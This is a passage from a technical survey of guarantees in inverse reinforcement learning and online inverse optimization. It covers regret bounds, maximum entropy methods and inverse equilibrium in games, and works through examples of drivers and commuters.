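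The agnostic guarantee therefore allows the learner to be wrong on every trip, and this can happen. The update after each morning trip makes the toll road attractive, so the learner wrongly predicts "accept" for the evening. The evening update returns the weights to zero, where the two options tie. If the learner breaks ties in favour of "refuse", it is also wrong every morning.

For this driver, the weights that minimise the average hinge loss plus the penalty are zero. The driver is therefore also a counterexample to a common account of slack, though that account is often right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that slack makes it possible to compute a nontrivial and informative reward from imperfect demonstrations.

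More data do not remove the problem. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) find in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that, even with unlimited data, minimising the hinge loss also minimises the prediction error only under restrictive conditions. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 40 per cent of days and routes B and C on 30 per cent each, and every wrong forecast has a loss of 1. The best forecast is A. Weights that put A ahead by one point have a hinge loss of 0 on A days and 2 on the others, an average of 1.2. Weights that leave all three routes tied have a hinge loss of 1 every day. The tied weights therefore have the lower average hinge loss, even though they give no information about which route the commuter prefers.

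If the commuter took A on more than half of all days, minimising the hinge loss would give the right forecast. Nowak-Vila and colleagues extend this condition from simple right-or-wrong losses to any loss that is a distance between answers. The count of cells off the teacher's path is not a distance, because it can change when the two paths swap roles. In the worked example, it is 4 one way and 6 the other. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) adds that the condition is much harder to meet when the answer has many parts, as a path does, because the number of possible answers is exponentially large. The paper proposes a replacement for the hinge loss, which Nowak-Vila and colleagues report always leads to the right forecast in the limit but requires a harder computation.

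So the 2007 bound is most informative about teachers who nearly always take the same path when they face the same problem, and whose paths score best by a clear margin under some set of weights. Such teachers behave much as if they had a utility function, though the theorem does not imply that they have one.

### Feedback after every problem

The online bound holds without probabilistic assumptions, but only if the teacher shows the right path after every forecast. Suppose the first thousand maps contain only road and grass, and every later map has ice. When ice first appears, its weight is still zero because no earlier path crossed any. The learner will misjudge ice for a while, then correct the weight if the teacher keeps showing the right path. If the teacher has stopped, the learner will keep making the same mistake, and the bound does not apply to those rounds.

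A robot whose operator corrects each planned path meets this requirement, and so does a navigation service that sees which route each driver takes. For such a service, the no-regret guarantee applies to trips to new destinations. A transport planner who has to forecast the traffic on a bridge before it is built gets no feedback in time to improve the forecast.

The bounds hold for any sequence of problems, including one that depends on the learner's own mistakes. Bagnell explains why this matters when a controller learns to steer from recordings of a driver. A small error can take the controller somewhere the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to err again. If the chance of error per decision is ε, the number of errors over n decisions can grow like n²ε instead of nε. The remedy is to let the learner drive while the teacher gives the correct actions, and to train the learner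 on those corrections with a no-regret algorithm. In a driving game, ordinary copying averaged 3 to 4 failures per lap, while the corrected learner had almost none with the same number of examples.

With feedback, we can also quantify the benefit of reusing old weights in a new setting. Ratliff and colleagues suggest, as one way to use prior knowledge, penalising the distance from a prior guess w₀ instead of the distance from zero. If the learner also starts from w₀, the derivation above still holds, with ‖w* − w₀‖ in place of ‖w*‖. Suppose w₀ holds the weights from a source problem and the rounds come from the target problem. If the best weights for the target lie within 0.2 of the old ones, the excess in the worked example over 100 maps falls from 3.9 wrong cells per map to about 0.7. The mapping from features to utility therefore need not stay exactly the same for the old weights to help,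 but the less the best weights change, the less the learner has to relearn.

### From a long run to a single new problem

A planner with a fixed set of past examples and one forecast to make needs a different guarantee. *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile) shows how to derive one from an online learner if all the problems are independent draws from one distribution.

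The learner chose wₜ before seeing problem t, so rₜ(wₜ) is a fair test of those weights. Any single test may be lucky or unlucky, but over T rounds the luck mostly cancels, and a standard inequality limits how much can remain. The next step is to average all the weight vectors into one, w̄. Because the hinge loss is convex, the expected hinge loss of w̄ is no higher than the average of the expected hinge losses of the wₜ. The prediction loss is lower still. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the expected prediction loss of w̄ on a new problem is at most

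(1/T) Σ rₜ(wₜ) + R√(2 ln(1/δ)/T),

where R is the largest value that the hinge loss can take. The 2007 paper prints this bound without R, which is correct if the hinge loss never exceeds 1. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and R = 6, the hinge loss at the first step of the worked example, the last term is about 0.46 of a cell. The guarantee is for the averaged weights and not for the final ones. The averaging step also has to use the hinge loss, since it fails for losses that are not convex.

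A "problem" in this theorem consists of a map, a goal and the teacher's path. The new map can be one that nobody has seen before, as long as it comes from the same process as the old maps. If a navigation company samples a thousand trips from one city in one month, the bound covers another trip sampled in the same way, even if its destination is not in the sample. The bound does not cover trips in another city or trips after a bridge opens.

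*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a faster rate for a related method. Its model assumes that the agent takes better actions more often, though not always, and it forecasts probabilities instead of a single path. When rewards are linear in the features, the excess error of the forecast falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, compared with roughly 1/√n in the bounds above. The guarantee also holds under misspecification, but it covers only forecasts of the demonstrator's own trajectories, not of behaviour after the problem has changed.

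In the worked example, such bounds are little help in predicting the teacher's choice on a single new map of a different kind. The weights (−0.39, −1.39) and (−0.1, −1.15) both make the planner follow the teacher's six cells of road, and would do so on any number of similar maps. On the map with 12 cells of road or 3 of grass, the first set predicts that the teacher will cross the grass. The second gives the road a score of −1.2 and the grass −3.45, so it predicts the road. The margin criterion selects the second set only because it separates the paths more widely on the old maps, which is no evidence of how many cells of road the teacher would drive to avoid a cell of grass.

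## Regret bounds when an agent chooses repeatedly from changing options

Ratliff and colleagues bound the number of cells where a planned path leaves the teacher's. Since 2017, other papers have measured the utility the agent would lose by following the learner's forecasts. This measure allows much stronger guarantees, and several papers between August and November 2026 proved guarantees within a constant factor of the best possible. But most of these theorems assume that the agent has one fixed utility and always maximises it, which Ratliff and colleagues do not assume.

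Researchers call the problem online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, had navigation services in mind, which recommend a route and then see the one the driver takes. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, describe a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. Each round has three steps:

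1. A new set of options Xₜ arrives, with d features describing each option.
2. The learner recommends an option x̂ₜ from the set.
3. The agent chooses xₜ, an option with the highest utility w*·x, and the learner sees the choice.

The hidden weights w* stay the same throughout, but the sets can change in any way, even if an adversary picks them to exploit the learner's mistakes. A new bridge, a closed road or a trip to an unfamiliar town is simply another round. The total utility shortfall after T rounds is

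R_T = Σ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

No term is negative, because xₜ is the best option under w*. The learner never observes the terms. The resident sees the attending's choice, but not how much worse the resident's own proposal was. To fix the scale, most of these papers assume that w* and every option have length at most 1, so each term is at most 2.

Most of the learners are "proper", meaning that they have an estimate ŵₜ of the weights before the options appear and recommend the option that scores highest under it. An analyst can read the current weights off a proper learner and use them in another planner.

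### A bound from gradient descent

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and showed that standard online learning methods can solve it. Let gₜ = x̂ₜ − xₜ be the difference between the recommended and the chosen option. After each round, the learner takes a small step against it:

ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ − αgₜ.

This is Ratliff and colleagues' update without the margin and without the penalty on large weights. Write zₜ for gₜ·(ŵₜ − w*). As in the proof of the online bound for their method, we expand the squared distance from the weights to w* and add up the rounds, and the distances cancel except for the first and last. If the learner starts at zero, the first distance is at most 1, and no gₜ is longer than 2, so

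Σ zₜ ≤ 1/(2α) + 2αT,

which equals 2√T when α = 1/(2√T). The last step is to split zₜ into two parts:

zₜ = ŵₜ·(x̂ₜ − xₜ) + w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

The first part is never negative, because the learner recommended the option that scores highest under ŵₜ. Dropping it leaves the utility shortfall, so R_T ≤ 2√T.

The total shortfall is at most 20 over 100 rounds and 200 over 10,000, so the limit on the average shortfall per round falls from 0.2 to 0.02. This learner doesn't need the value of T, because its weights start at zero and changing α multiplies them all by the same number, which leaves its recommendations the same.

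### Ruling out weights

For online problems with arbitrary linear costs, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds. A learner gets more information from an optimal choice than from an arbitrary cost, because the choice rules out every weight vector under which the recommended option would be better than the chosen one. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) used this information in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* to prove a regret bound that grows only logarithmically in T.

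Besbes and colleagues began with a single forecast from past data. Their rule uses the direction at the centre of the narrowest cone that contains all the weights consistent with the past choices. They prove that no other rule has a smaller worst-case shortfall on an arbitrary new problem. For weights of length 1 and options at most 1 apart, this shortfall is sin α, where α is the angle between the cone's centre and its edge, provided α is at most 90 degrees.

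For the toll driver in the earlier example, a minute is worth between 0.40 and 1.00 euro. In the plane of minutes and euros, those two limits are 23.2 degrees apart, so α is 11.6 degrees and sin α is about 0.20. In the central direction, a minute is worth 0.66 euro, which implies that the driver will avoid the bridge that saves 10 minutes for 7 euros. This guarantee requires the features and the fixed utility to be correct, but it needs neither random draws nor later feedback, so a planner can use it for a single forecast.

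The same rule can fail badly when applied round after round. Besbes and colleagues construct a sequence of problems in which it loses a substantial amount every time and learns almost nothing. This can happen because the centre of the cone depends only on its outermost directions, and a choice can rule out many weights without moving those. They fix this by surrounding the remaining weights with a smoother, elliptical cone. An adversary can then make the learner lose heavily or keep it from learning, but not both. The resulting regret bound is of order d⁴ ln T. In simulations of shoppers who fill a basket within a budget, their algorithms outperformed Bärmann and colleagues' in every case tested.

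Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the regret bound to order d ln T by using the centroid of the remaining weights. Any cut through the centroid of a convex set removes at least 37 per cent of its volume, so large mistakes shrink the set quickly. To keep the set from becoming too thin, the algorithm thickens it by about 1/T. After some multiple of d ln T large mistakes, the set is about as small as the added thickness, and each remaining round adds at most about 1/T to the regret.

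Finding that centroid is expensive, because the set has a new face for every past choice. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* estimates the work at d⁵T³ operations per round or more. For 25 features and 1,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁶ operations. The paper reaches the same d ln T with about d² operations and one projection per round, using the online Newton step. This method keeps a matrix of how much it has learned in each direction and takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored. Let B be the largest value that zₜ can take. The method guarantees that

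Σ zₜ ≤ A + (1/5B) Σ zₜ²,

where A is of order B·d·ln T. When the agent optimises, neither part of zₜ is negative. So zₜ lies between 0 and B, and zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ. The last term is then at most a fifth of the left-hand side, and Σ zₜ ≤ 1.25A. The shortfall is no larger, as before.

### Bounds that stop growing

Even d ln T grows without limit as T increases. Gollapudi and colleagues also had an algorithm whose total shortfall stays finite, but its bound is exponential in d ln d. Whether a finite bound could be polynomial in d remained open until August 2026, when Dewasurendra proved one of order d in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*.

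Dewasurendra's learner recommends the option that receives the most weighted votes from a very large set of tests. Each test consists of a candidate weight vector and a tolerance, and accepts any option within that tolerance of the best under those weights. After seeing the agent's choice, the learner discards every test that rejects it, and doubles the vote of every test that accepts the choice but rejects the recommendation. The total vote cannot rise, because the recommended option had at least as much support as the chosen one.

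At every tolerance, some candidate is close enough to w* that its test always survives. Its vote doubles whenever the shortfall exceeds twice the tolerance. The total never exceeds 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. With two features, as in the toll example, at most 35 recommendations can have a shortfall greater than a thousandth of the largest possible one. Adding these limits over all tolerances gives the bound of order d.

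The number of tests grows like T raised to a power of order d, so the method is practical only with a few features. The learner is also improper, meaning that its recommendations need not come from a single weight vector. It can therefore make a recommendation for any new set of options, but an analyst cannot use it to read off the value of a minute.

Cai and colleagues soon reached regret of order d with a proper learner that needs only about d² operations per round. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt, and the human authors checked the proof and extended it. The algorithm resembles the online Newton step, but scales each update of its matrix by how much remains to be learned in the update's direction. With one feature, the squared step lengths then shrink like 1/t² instead of 1/t, so their sum stays finite rather than growing like ln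 T.

The same month, Sakaue (2026) showed in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that the best achievable bound grows as √d. Sakaue's learner randomises its recommendations and has an expected shortfall of at most 2²¹√d for every T, while no learner can guarantee less than √d once T is at least d. Sakaue's algorithm is also impractical, and Sakaue asked whether a fast one could reach order √d. In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* that one can. Their learner is proper and deterministic, and its total shortfall stays below 13√d. They modified Cai and colleagues' algorithm to undo an old matrix update once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the learner made that update.

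| Method | Total shortfall, without constants | Operations per round, besides finding the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | d, plus a projection |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | d⁴ ln T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | d ln T | d⁵T³ or more |
| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, 2025 | d ln T | d², plus a projection |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | T to a power of order d |
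| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | d² |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d, in expectation | dT to a power of order d |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | td² + t²d in round t |

The constants in these bounds matter in practice. With 25 features, Gupta and colleagues' bound is about 64 for any number of rounds, and the gradient method's bound of 2√T exceeds it after roughly 1,000 rounds. Cai and colleagues' bound is about 520, which 2√T exceeds after 67,500 rounds. Sakaue's is about 10 million, which 2√T would exceed only after 27 trillion rounds, though Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant.

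These are strong results for the transfer argument. They bound the agent's total loss from all changes of options that the same features can describe, however many there are, provided that w* stays fixed and the agent's choice follows each forecast.

### The price of a taste not yet revealed

The lower bound of √d comes from the following construction. A coin toss sets each feature's weight to 1/√d or −1/√d. In round 1 the two options differ only in the first feature, which is +1 in one option and −1 in the other. In round 2 they differ in the same way, but only in the second feature, and so on for d rounds. Earlier choices give no information about the current feature's weight, so any recommendation has an even chance of being wrong. A wrong recommendation adds 2/√d to the regret, so the expected regret is 1/√d per round and √d in total.

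The learner therefore incurs regret the first time a choice depends on a direction of taste that the agent has not yet revealed. If a driver's past routes never differed in scenery, the first forecast that depends on scenery is a guess. Gupta and colleagues' upper bound means that, up to a constant factor, a good learner's total regret is little more than the regret from these first guesses.

Cai and colleagues point out that this unavoidable shortfall stays the same even if the learner finds out its exact shortfall at the end of every round, because the learner has to commit before the agent chooses. Features that never vary, however, do not add to the shortfall. If the options only ever differ along k directions, a version of their algorithm keeps the total shortfall below 84k, however many features the analyst records.

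*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* gives the lower bound as d rather than √d because it uses a different scale. Its construction makes the options' feature vectors longer as d grows, so a wrong recommendation adds the same regret whatever the number of features. On the scale used here, the weight vector must have length 1, so d weights of equal size can each be only 1/√d.

### When the mistakes run out

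Even when the total shortfall is finite, the number of wrong forecasts can be infinite, because the errors can keep getting smaller. Researchers have to restrict the options to rule this out.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* does this for M-convex sets. These are sets of whole-number bundles in which swapping single units can bring any two bundles closer together. One example is the set of all possible choices of 3 dishes from a menu of 10. In an M-convex set, a bundle is best exactly when no single swap improves it. So if no two dishes are equally good, a diner who picks three shows that they prefer each of them to each of the other seven.

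The learner keeps a list of these comparisons and recommends according to any ranking that agrees with it. If the recommendation is wrong, the diner's choice must reveal a comparison that was not on the list. Ten dishes make 45 pairs, so the learner can make at most 45 mistakes, even if restrictions on which dishes go together change every day. For d dishes, the limit is d(d − 1)/2 mistakes, and a more elaborate method has a total shortfall of order d ln d. However, the features here are the dishes themselves, so a dish that has never been on the menu has no weight, and the theorem applies only to new combinations of known dishes.

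*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) covers other whole-number options, provided their range is limited and one option is strictly best in every round. Suppose tolls are whole euros up to 20 and savings are whole minutes up to 60. A driver accepts an offer if a minute is worth more than the toll divided by the minutes saved. Only finitely many such fractions exist, so the driver's value of time lies in a gap between two neighbouring ones. Once the learner's estimate is in the same gap, the learner makes no more mistakes.

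With more features, the learner needs a weight vector that scores the right option above the others by at least some fixed margin in every possible round. Kitaoka shows that such a vector exists when the options are described by whole numbers. Gradient descent and the online Newton step then make only finitely many mistakes. For weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, the Newton bound on the total shortfall is of order d²M ln(2M), where d is the number of features and M measures the range of the whole numbers. The bound for gradient descent grows exponentially with d. Pricing in cents instead of euros narrows the margin and weakens the guarantees.

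### Agents who do not maximise

The bounds so far are no-regret but not agnostic, because they assume that every choice is optimal under w*. The proofs by Cai and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues need only the somewhat weaker assumption that, in every round, the attending's choice is at least as good as the resident's proposal by the attending's own criterion.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* drops this condition too. Let Δ_T be the total utility that the agent forgoes through its own poor choices:

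Δ_T = Σ [ max over x in Xₜ of w*·x − w*·xₜ ].

The paper measures the learner's shortfall against what the agent chose. In general, no learner could guarantee a small shortfall against the best options, because an agent who always picks the same useless option reveals nothing about which options are best.

A poor choice can make zₜ negative, so zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ may fail. But zₜ² is still at most Bzₜ plus 2B times the utility that the agent forgoes in that round. The learner runs about ln T copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and combines their estimates, because it cannot know Δ_T in advance. Its total shortfall is then of order

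d ln T + √(Δ_T · d ln T).

In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (November 2026), Sakaue improved this bound to √d + d^(1/4)·√Δ_T, which depends on T only through Δ_T. Suppose an agent with 25 features forgoes 0.01 of utility in each of 10,000 rounds, so that Δ_T is 100. Leaving out constants, the 2025 bound is about 380 and the new one is about 27.

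If an agent is always slightly careless, Δ_T grows in proportion to T, but because of the square root, the learner's average shortfall relative to the agent's choices still tends to zero. Cai and colleagues' bound for occasional bad choices grows in proportion to the utility lost in them, and their algorithm needs an upper limit on that loss beforehand. With M-convex options, a learner can tolerate C arbitrary choices by the agent without knowing C, but its bound is also multiplied by C + 1.

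Sakaue's inequality holds for every weight vector in the permitted set, so it does not require any of them to be the agent's true utility. But without a true utility, a small shortfall may no longer mean that the agent loses little. The driver who values time more in the morning than in the evening is an example. If a minute is worth 0.30 euro, paying 3 euros to save 10 minutes is exactly as good as refusing. Both Δ_T and the learner's shortfall are then zero under that weight, whatever the learner recommends. Yet by the driver's own morning and evening values, each wrong recommendation costs at least 1 euro, and the gradient learner, like Ratliff and colleagues' learner, can be wrong on every trip.

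### Wrong forecasts and unknown weights

Even when the agent has a fixed utility, a learner with a small total shortfall can keep making wrong forecasts. Suppose a minute is worth 0.70 euro to a driver, and the learner estimates 0.60. If a bridge saves 10 minutes and the toll is 6.50 euros, the learner predicts that the driver will refuse, but the driver crosses, and the shortfall is 0.50 euro. If the estimate then rises to 0.68, a toll of 6.90 euros makes the forecast wrong again, with a shortfall of 0.10 euro. An adversary who always sets the toll between the estimated and true values of the time saved can make every forecast wrong without violating any of the bounds.

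Such near-ties are rare if the offers are random draws from one source. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* that the chance of a wrong forecast then falls in proportion to d/T. Like the earlier bounds for random draws, this one does not cover a new bridge.

A small shortfall is also weak evidence about the weights. Suppose that for years the toll driver sees only two offers, 12 minutes for 3 euros and 1 minute for 3 euros, and that all the remaining weights imply the same choice on each. A learner that starts with an estimate of 0.50 forecasts every trip correctly and never changes its estimate. The driver's choices do not narrow the range of possible weights, so when the 7 euro bridge opens, the worst-case shortfall from the learner's forecast is as large as it was at the start.

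## Guarantees for every possible utility at once

The learners in the last section search for the agent's weights. An observer can instead leave the weights unknown and look for a forecast that is as good for the agent as the real behaviour, whatever the weights are. This works for a single agent in a familiar problem. Waugh and colleagues extended it to games, but needed an extra assumption to apply it to a new game.

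### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform as well as a teacher without knowing the teacher's reward. Let μ(π) list the discounted feature totals that policy π is expected to accumulate, and let μ_E be the same list for the teacher. With a linear reward, the value of π is w·μ(π), so a policy π̃ with the teacher's totals has the teacher's value under every w. If the totals are only close, then

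|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖.

For weights of length at most 1, the two values differ by no more than the distance between the two lists. The proof doesn't use the true weights, so the observer doesn't need to find them. It also doesn't assume the teacher is optimal, though a policy that matches a poor teacher will perform equally poorly.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng adapted Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which adds a rival policy to its list in each round. Their version considers only weight vectors of length at most 1, and stops once no such weights let the teacher beat every listed policy by more than ε. Some mixture of the listed policies, with one chosen at random at the start of each run, then has feature totals within ε of the teacher's. With k features, the algorithm stops after at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · ln(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds.

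The observer must also estimate μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations. For 10 features and a discount factor of 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 12,000 demonstrations to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95 per cent probability. Their experiments needed far fewer. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30 per cent of moves went astray, the learner came close to the teacher's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the teacher's actions needed many more. In a driving simulator, the learner reproduced five driving styles from two minutes of each, including one that hit as many cars as possible.

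As one would expect for that style, the learned weights gave collisions a positive reward. But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This matters for transfer because the guarantee they do have covers only the problem in which the teacher was observed. If a bridge opens, the teacher's totals of minutes and euros will change to values the observer doesn't know. The observer can still plan with the learned weights, but the proof no longer applies.

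### Choosing among the behaviours that match

Behaviours with the same value can be quite different. Suppose a commuter can take a free road, a long toll road that saves 10 minutes for 4 euros, or a short toll road that saves 5 minutes for 2 euros. The commuter takes the free road on half of all days and the long toll road on the other half, saving 5 minutes and paying 2 euros a day on average. A forecast that the commuter always takes the short toll road has the same averages, so it has the same value under every linear utility, even though it is wrong every day.

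Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice by taking the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(y) log P(y). This is the distribution that favours particular paths no more than the feature totals require. It has the form

P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Z,

where f(y) lists the feature totals of path y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal utility are equally likely, and each extra point of utility multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. To fit the weights, the learner raises the weight of any feature that the agent collects more of than the forecast implies, and lowers it in the opposite case, until the totals match.

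For the commuter, this gives each road a probability of one third. If the commuter took the long toll road on 80 per cent of days and the free road on the rest, the forecast would be 68 per cent for the long toll road, 24 per cent for the short one and 8 per cent for the free road.

A guarantee about log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, justifies this choice. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the true behaviour from all those that match the observed totals. Under the formula above, the logarithm of P(y) depends on y only through w·f(y), so the expected loss is the same for every behaviour the adversary can pick. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the adversary picks P itself, so P has the lowest worst-case expected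 loss.

In the first commuter example, that loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits a day. A forecaster who knew the commuter's habit would have a loss of 1 bit a day. The forecast "always the short toll road" has an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to what the commuter does.

### When the outcomes are random

Entropy over whole paths is the wrong measure when actions have random results. Gleave and Toyer explain that it includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with one outcome or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and all three outcomes have the same features. Entropy is highest when the three paths are equally likely, so the forecast is that the agent will gamble two times in three, even though the features give it no reason to prefer the gamble.

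Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the uncertainty about each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. The forecast for the gamble is then one half. For a task with a fixed number of steps, their solution is Bellman's equation with a soft maximum in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

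V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The forecast probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). An analyst can forecast behaviour in a changed problem by putting the new dynamics p into these equations and keeping the fitted weights w. However, the worst-case guarantee requires known dynamics and true behaviour that matches the specified totals. Nobody has measured those totals in the changed problem, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the fitted weights and the softened choice rule are right.

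This method works better with imperfect demonstrations than maximum margin planning does. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both methods to five simulated flights of a hovering helicopter with noise in the controls. No cost function made these flights optimal, and the controller built from the maximum margin weights performed poorly. The controller built from the maximum entropy weights had a lower true cost than the demonstrated flights. It could improve on them because the maximum entropy model predicts actions scattered around the best ones, and removing that scatter lowers a quadratic cost.

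### Every set of weights or the best set

Ratliff and colleagues compare their learner's prediction errors with the hinge loss of the best fixed weights, without assuming that the agent has a utility function. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is about value and holds for every set of weights, but it is of interest only if the agent's utility is close to a weighted sum of the listed features. The possible loss grows in proportion to the largest gap, in any state, between the reward and such a sum. A taxi driver who goes to station C for the coffee, for example, may be much worse off under a policy that matches only waiting times.

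The maximum entropy method has both kinds of guarantee. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising entropy under the matching constraint gives the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the observed paths. Therefore, no other weights in the exponential formula give a lower average log loss on the data, even if no utility function generated the behaviour.

For example, a maximum margin learner can be wrong on every trip by the driver who pays 3 euros to save 10 minutes every morning but refuses to every evening. The maximum entropy forecast is 50 per cent for each trip, with a loss of 1 bit per trip. This forecast is calibrated given these features, but it is of little use to a planner who wants to know how busy the road will be in the evening.

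### Deviation regret in games

When several agents act at once, each agent's utility depends on what the others do, so none of them can maximise it alone. Suppose two drivers choose between a highway and a side road. The highway takes 20 minutes for one driver but 30 if both use it, and the side road always takes 25. A signal sends one driver to each road and alternates who gets the highway, so each drives for 22.5 minutes on average.

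Waugh and colleagues judge such joint behaviour by its deviation regret. A deviation f is a rule such as "take the side road whenever the signal says highway". Let σ be the distribution of joint actions, and let r_f(σ) list the average change in each feature for the player who deviates. The deviation regret of σ under weights w is the largest possible gain:

Regret(σ | w) = max over f of w·r_f(σ).

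Either driver would take 5 minutes longer by ignoring the signal, so if both dislike travel time, their deviation regret is zero. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

Waugh and colleagues call players rational if they prefer joint behaviour with lower deviation regret. The players need not reach zero. Because the observer doesn't know the weights, the forecast σ̂ has to satisfy a stronger condition, strong rationality:

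Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for every w.

If this holds, rational players do not prefer their actual behaviour to the forecast, whatever their weights. It also follows that if the actual behaviour is within ε of an equilibrium under the true weights, so is the forecast. If the condition fails, some weights would make the players prefer their actual behaviour.

"Prefer" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the forecast has each driver pick a road by tossing a coin. The highway then takes 25 minutes on average, the same as the side road, so nobody gains by deviating and the deviation regret is zero. This forecast is strongly rational and has the highest possible entropy, so the method selects it. Yet each driver's average trip is 2.5 minutes longer than under the signal.

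In the extended version of the paper, Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not preserve the players' total utility. They suggest also requiring the forecast to match each player's expected features, as Abbeel and Ng do. In the two-road example, this requirement recovers the signal exactly.

### From the condition to a forecast

Strong rationality is a condition on infinitely many weight vectors, but it is equivalent to a finite list of constraints. For each deviation f,

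r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_fg · r_g(σ),

where the numbers η_fg are not negative and add up to 1 for each f. In words, the feature changes from any deviation under the forecast must be a weighted average of the feature changes from deviations under the observed behaviour. If they are not, a plane separates them from all such averages, and the direction at right angles to that plane is a weight vector under which the forecast has more regret.

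These constraints are linear in σ̂ and η, so the observer can efficiently find the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. Waugh and colleagues call the method maximum entropy inverse correlated equilibrium. Its forecast has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f w_f·r_f(a)),

with a separate weight vector w_f for each deviation. Joint actions that players would regret under these weights get a low probability. The forecast has the lowest worst-case log loss if the actual behaviour is any that satisfies strong rationality.

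The observer needs accurate averages only for the feature changes, which are far fewer than the joint actions. For K features and a set Φ of deviations,

M ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|Φ|K/δ)

observations ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimated regret exceeds the true regret by at most εΔ‖w‖₁. Here Δ is the largest possible feature change, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. (The extended version prints a quarter of this number, which is right if Δ measures the full range from the lowest change to the highest.) Seven drivers with four routes each have 112 ways to swap one route for another, if we include swapping a route for itself as Waugh and colleagues do. With four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound asks for about 1,960 observations. For fourteen drivers, the number of joint actions rises from 16,384 to 268 million, but the bound rises only to about 2,100.

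Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) raised a difficulty in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, which studies games that last many steps, such as a navigation service that guides drivers at every junction. They prove that a learned service can match the original in every situation the drivers reach, and so give equal value under every reward, but still leave drivers with far more reason to deviate from its advice. A driver who ignores the advice may reach a junction that the demonstrations never covered, where the learned advice can be arbitrarily bad. The extra regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps. To limit it, the learner needs demonstrations that cover those situations, or a teacher who answers questions about them.

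The other difficulty is that low regret can fit many different behaviours, as in the two-road example. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, fit a single weight vector by minimising the total gain that players could make by deviating from the observed actions. They give conditions under which a small gain does imply an accurate prediction. Let x̂ be the observed actions and x* the equilibrium that the weights predict. Then

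(μ − L/2) · ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ total gain from deviating,

where μ measures how strongly the game pushes players back towards equilibrium, and L how sharply the benefit of changing one's own action varies. If both are 2 and the total gain is 0.01, the observed actions are within 0.1 of the prediction. If μ is no more than half of L, the inequality is no help. In a simulation of 20 firms selling in seven markets, the method stayed accurate on noisy data that gave an earlier method degenerate estimates.

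Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, object that Waugh and colleagues' method for learning utilities imposes equilibrium conditions on the observed frequencies instead of fitting an equilibrium distribution to them. In one of their alternatives, each player keeps responding, with some randomness, to the other's last move. For given weights and a given degree of randomness, play settles into a single long-run distribution, so an analyst who applies the weights to a new game gets one forecast instead of several possible equilibria.

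### Transfer rationality

To forecast behaviour in a new game, Waugh and colleagues have to connect regret there with regret in the old game. They assume what they call transfer rationality. If σ is the behaviour in the old game and σ′ the behaviour in the new one, then for some constant κ > 0,

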